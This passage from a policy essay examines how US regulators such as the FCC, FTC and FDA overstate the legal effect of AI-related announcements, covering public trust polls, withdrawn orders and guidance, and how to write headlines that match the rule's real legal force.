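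Broadcasters need the FCC to renew their licences, so they have reason to fear even a legally weak threat. Parrillo found the same among companies waiting for an agency's approval. Robocallers need nothing from the FCC and can learn from experience that a threat is empty. An agency that bluffs therefore probably loses the most credibility with the people it has the fewest other ways to influence.

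### What polls show about trust

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 62% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center.

The Next Web suggested that the public had noticed the lack of a coherent federal framework, but the party figures fit a political explanation better. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats had become the more sceptical party. Exaggerated announcements would not explain this reversal. They might explain part of the overall five-point rise, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of everything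 else that happened in those two years.

Other polls from 2026 show people complaining that the government does too little.

- In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans.
- Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).
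- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to do the regulating.

These findings are slight evidence against the idea that bold announcements win public confidence, since most people are dissatisfied after several years of them. But the figures might have been worse without the announcements, and none of the findings measures whether people think officials exaggerate the rules they have made.

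So no evidence links the fall in trust to overstatement. Researchers could test for a link by randomly assigning people to three groups and comparing their trust in the regulator. One group would be told that an announcement had exaggerated a rule, another that a new administration had repealed a rule, and the third would be told neither.

### Orders and guidance that agencies withdrew

The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, is the closest an American agency has come to admitting that overreach on AI harmed it. In September 2024 the agency accused Rytr of giving customers the means to produce false reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for writing reviews. The FTC announced that December that its commissioners had approved the final order by 3 votes to 2. The agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses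 Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation. It did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself or knew that customers would publish false reviews, and its tool had honest uses. They wrote that keeping an order "untethered from an actual legal violation" undermines the agency's enforcement mission.

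The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case is weak evidence about overstatement, because Chairman Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted for it, had dissented from the original case, and the White House had told the agency to review orders that burden AI. Rytr settled, so no court judged the FTC's 2024 legal theory. Gellhorn warned in 1973 that agencies leave new legal theories untested when they rely on publicity for pressure, and settlements can have the same effect. Other companies could reasonably conclude that an FTC theory lasts only as long as the majority that adopted it.

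The commissioners cited the DoNotPay case, which concerned false claims about a "robot lawyer", as an example of enforcement that should continue. Cases about plainly false statements may be more likely to survive a change of administration than cases that rely on a new legal theory.

Agencies also removed guidance in 2025. According to a WIRED report quoted by Common Dreams, the FTC took down four years of business guidance posts, some of them about AI. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* counts at least three removed posts on AI topics. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, took down its guidance on hiring software in January 2025.

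None of these documents bound a company, so removing them changed nobody's duties. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still applies to employers that use software to choose staff, but someone who found only an error page might think otherwise. The Administrative Conference had advised agencies in 2021 to keep guidance that is no longer in effect available and label it clearly.

In January 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced revised guidance on some health software and promised a "new regulatory framework for AI". The guidance changes were modest, according to *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece published by RealClearHealth in June. By then Makary had resigned, and no instrument bound the next commissioner to his promise.

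All these reversals could have cost the agencies credibility even if they had worded every original announcement perfectly.

### Six facts to establish before writing

A press officer can avoid most gaps between an announcement and its legal effect by taking six facts from the legal instrument before writing the headline. The table lists these facts for three of the announcements discussed earlier.

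| Fact | FCC ruling, February 2024 | Executive order, December 2025 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Declaratory ruling | Executive order | Voluntary commitment |
| Legal power | The TCPA, a 1991 statute | The president's authority over federal agencies | None |
| Whom it binds | Nobody beyond those the TCPA already covered | Federal officials | Nobody, by law |
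| Start date | The TCPA already applied | 11 December 2025, with later deadlines for agencies | None at signing |
| Penalty, and who collects it | $500 to $1,500 a call, which the person called can claim in court; the FCC can also seek fines | None for companies; some states could lose broadband money | None |
| What remains lawful | Calls with consent, emergency calls, some noncommercial calls to landlines | Enforcing state AI laws | Anything that was lawful before |

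An accurate announcement uses a verb that fits the legal instrument. An agency "adopts" a legislative rule, "proposes" a draft and "confirms" its reading of a statute in a declaratory ruling. A president "directs agencies", and companies "promise". When the FCC announces a fine, it can write that it "finds" a caller liable for $6 million and will need to win in court to collect if the caller refuses to pay. That would avoid the "shall be made" wording that Justice Thomas thought had misled AT&T and Verizon.

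Announcements leave out the last row more often than any other. It also helps honest companies the most, since a pharmacy can learn from it that its reminder calls are still allowed.

### What existing standards require

American agencies already have standards for much of this, but most apply to guidance documents rather than to the announcements about them.

In a 2007 bulletin, the White House budget office told agencies that each significant guidance document should identify the people and activities it covers and the statute or regulation it concerns. The office also told them to avoid words such as "must" unless they were describing an existing duty or addressing their own staff. The bulletin did not apply to independent regulatory agencies, such as the FCC and the FTC.

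The Administrative Conference's 2017 recommendation on policy statements drew on Parrillo's interviews. It advises agencies to state prominently that a policy statement doesn't bind the public and that people may take a different lawful approach.

The FDA's good guidance practices go further because they are a regulation. They require each guidance document to carry a prominent notice that it is not binding. They also forbid the FDA from first announcing new regulatory expectations to a broad audience through speeches or press materials. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department could not have announced its new policy on the AI Diffusion Rule to exporters in a press release.

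The standard that deals most directly with press releases is ACUS's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), a recommendation that the Administrative Conference based on Gellhorn's work. It covers publicity that may harm the people it names, and asks agencies to:

- keep such publicity factual and accurate, without disparaging language
- disclose prominently when the information has a limited basis, such as an unproved allegation
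- correct errors in the same way they published the original, if someone named in it asks

These standards would suit any announcement of a rule. Under the correction standard, for instance, an agency that overstated a rule in a headline would put the correction in a headline and send it to the same reporters.

In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, Cortez found that the FDA and the FTC had taken the advice and adopted standards but that most agencies had not, and that social media posts had made official messages easier to misread. Cortez wants agencies to publish standards and courts to review publicity that agencies use as punishment. Court review would come too late for most overstated headlines and would not help people who misunderstood a rule but suffered no provable harm.

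### Three headlines rewritten

| | Published version | Accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal | FCC Confirms Robocall Consent Rules Cover AI Voices |
| December 2025 order | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence | President Tells Agencies to Challenge State AI Laws, Which Stay in Force |
| 2026 Accord | Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord | Six AI Companies Promise Outside Safety Audits in Voluntary Accord |

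The verb "confirms" comes from the FCC commissioners' ruling. Callers can see from "consent rules" that consent matters, and "cover" doesn't suggest a ban on the technology. The new headline is less frightening, but the FCC could restore some of the force in a second line, such as "Callers who break the rules can owe up to $1,500 a call". People who receive such calls would also learn from that line that they may be able to claim money, which they couldn't learn from "illegal".

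The official title of the December 2025 order describes a framework that the order didn't create, since Trump only asked advisers to recommend legislation for one. "Tells agencies" makes clear that the duty falls on agencies. "Challenge" replaces the claim in many news headlines that Trump had blocked the laws. The final clause was accurate when Trump signed the order, but an editor reusing it would have to check it, because a court paused enforcement of Colorado's law the following April. A newspaper could have used this headline, though the White House would be unlikely to choose it.

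The Accord headline, from a news report, contains nothing false, but a reader can't tell from it whether the companies have any legal duty. In the reworded headline, "promise" and "voluntary" make clear that the commitment isn't a legal duty. "AI" replaces "Super Intelligence", a name that would mislead most readers. "Outside safety audits" names the part of the Accord that outsiders can check most easily. Ending with "No Law Requires Them" would be unsafe, because legislators in California and Illinois were working on AI audits in 2026.

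### Whether disclaimers work

Disclaimers have often failed to offset an agency's misleading presentation. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded by the EPA's standard disclaimer in the air-monitoring case, and Parrillo's interviewees described companies that followed guidance regardless of its label. The FCC's "unofficial announcement" notice did not correct the headline above it.

The US government's 1964 report on smoking shows how reporters can miss a qualification. The committee had reviewed existing studies and done no experiments. This was disclosed in the report and the accompanying releases. But the committee had worked in strict secrecy, and officials released the report on a Saturday, apparently to get into the Sunday papers. They kept reporters in the room until the news conference ended. According to Gellhorn, the media presented the report as new research.

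Its main conclusion was right, however, and cigarette sales fell sharply, so one could fairly call the staging a public service. Officials had exaggerated how new the evidence was but not what it showed, and smokers who quit were better off. But a company that cancels a lawful service because of an exaggerated rule gains nothing comparable.

Attaching the official document seems to work better. The Securities and Exchange Commission once had trouble with overstated press releases, and Gellhorn reports that it solved the problem by summarising each action in the barest terms and attaching the official text. This is one scholar's judgement, without a count of errors before and after. The method also helps only readers who see the release itself. The FTC has long warned businesses that accurate text may not cure a false headline, since reasonable customers may read only the headline. Agencies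 could apply the same test to their own announcements.

Nobody appears to have tested disclaimers on announcements about AI rules.

### Accuracy and reach

A regulator may lose little coverage by wording its headlines accurately, though the nearest evidence comes from health research. In a 2014 study in the medical journal BMJ, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated the advice to readers, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. The researchers found little evidence that exaggeration won more coverage. Reporters may treat a regulator differently, since a ban is a bigger story than a clarification.

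A message can also spread widely without making any claim about the law. In 2021 the FDA tried to stop people from taking ivermectin, a drug for parasites, against COVID-19. Its post beginning "You are not a horse" went viral. Walters (2026), in *Communicative Administration*, reports that prescriptions and online searches about buying the drug fell sharply afterwards, though other causes may have contributed.

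Blunt advice also carries legal risk. Doctors who prescribed ivermectin sued the FDA over posts telling people not to take it for COVID-19, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that they had plausibly alleged the agency exceeded its authority. The FDA agreed to delete the posts in 2024. Its longer notice had explained that the drug was approved for some human uses, but the short post left this out.

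For voice-cloning scams, practical advice may be more useful than any statement about robocall law. If a relative seems to be calling in distress and asks for money, the person who answers can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, which works wherever the caller is.
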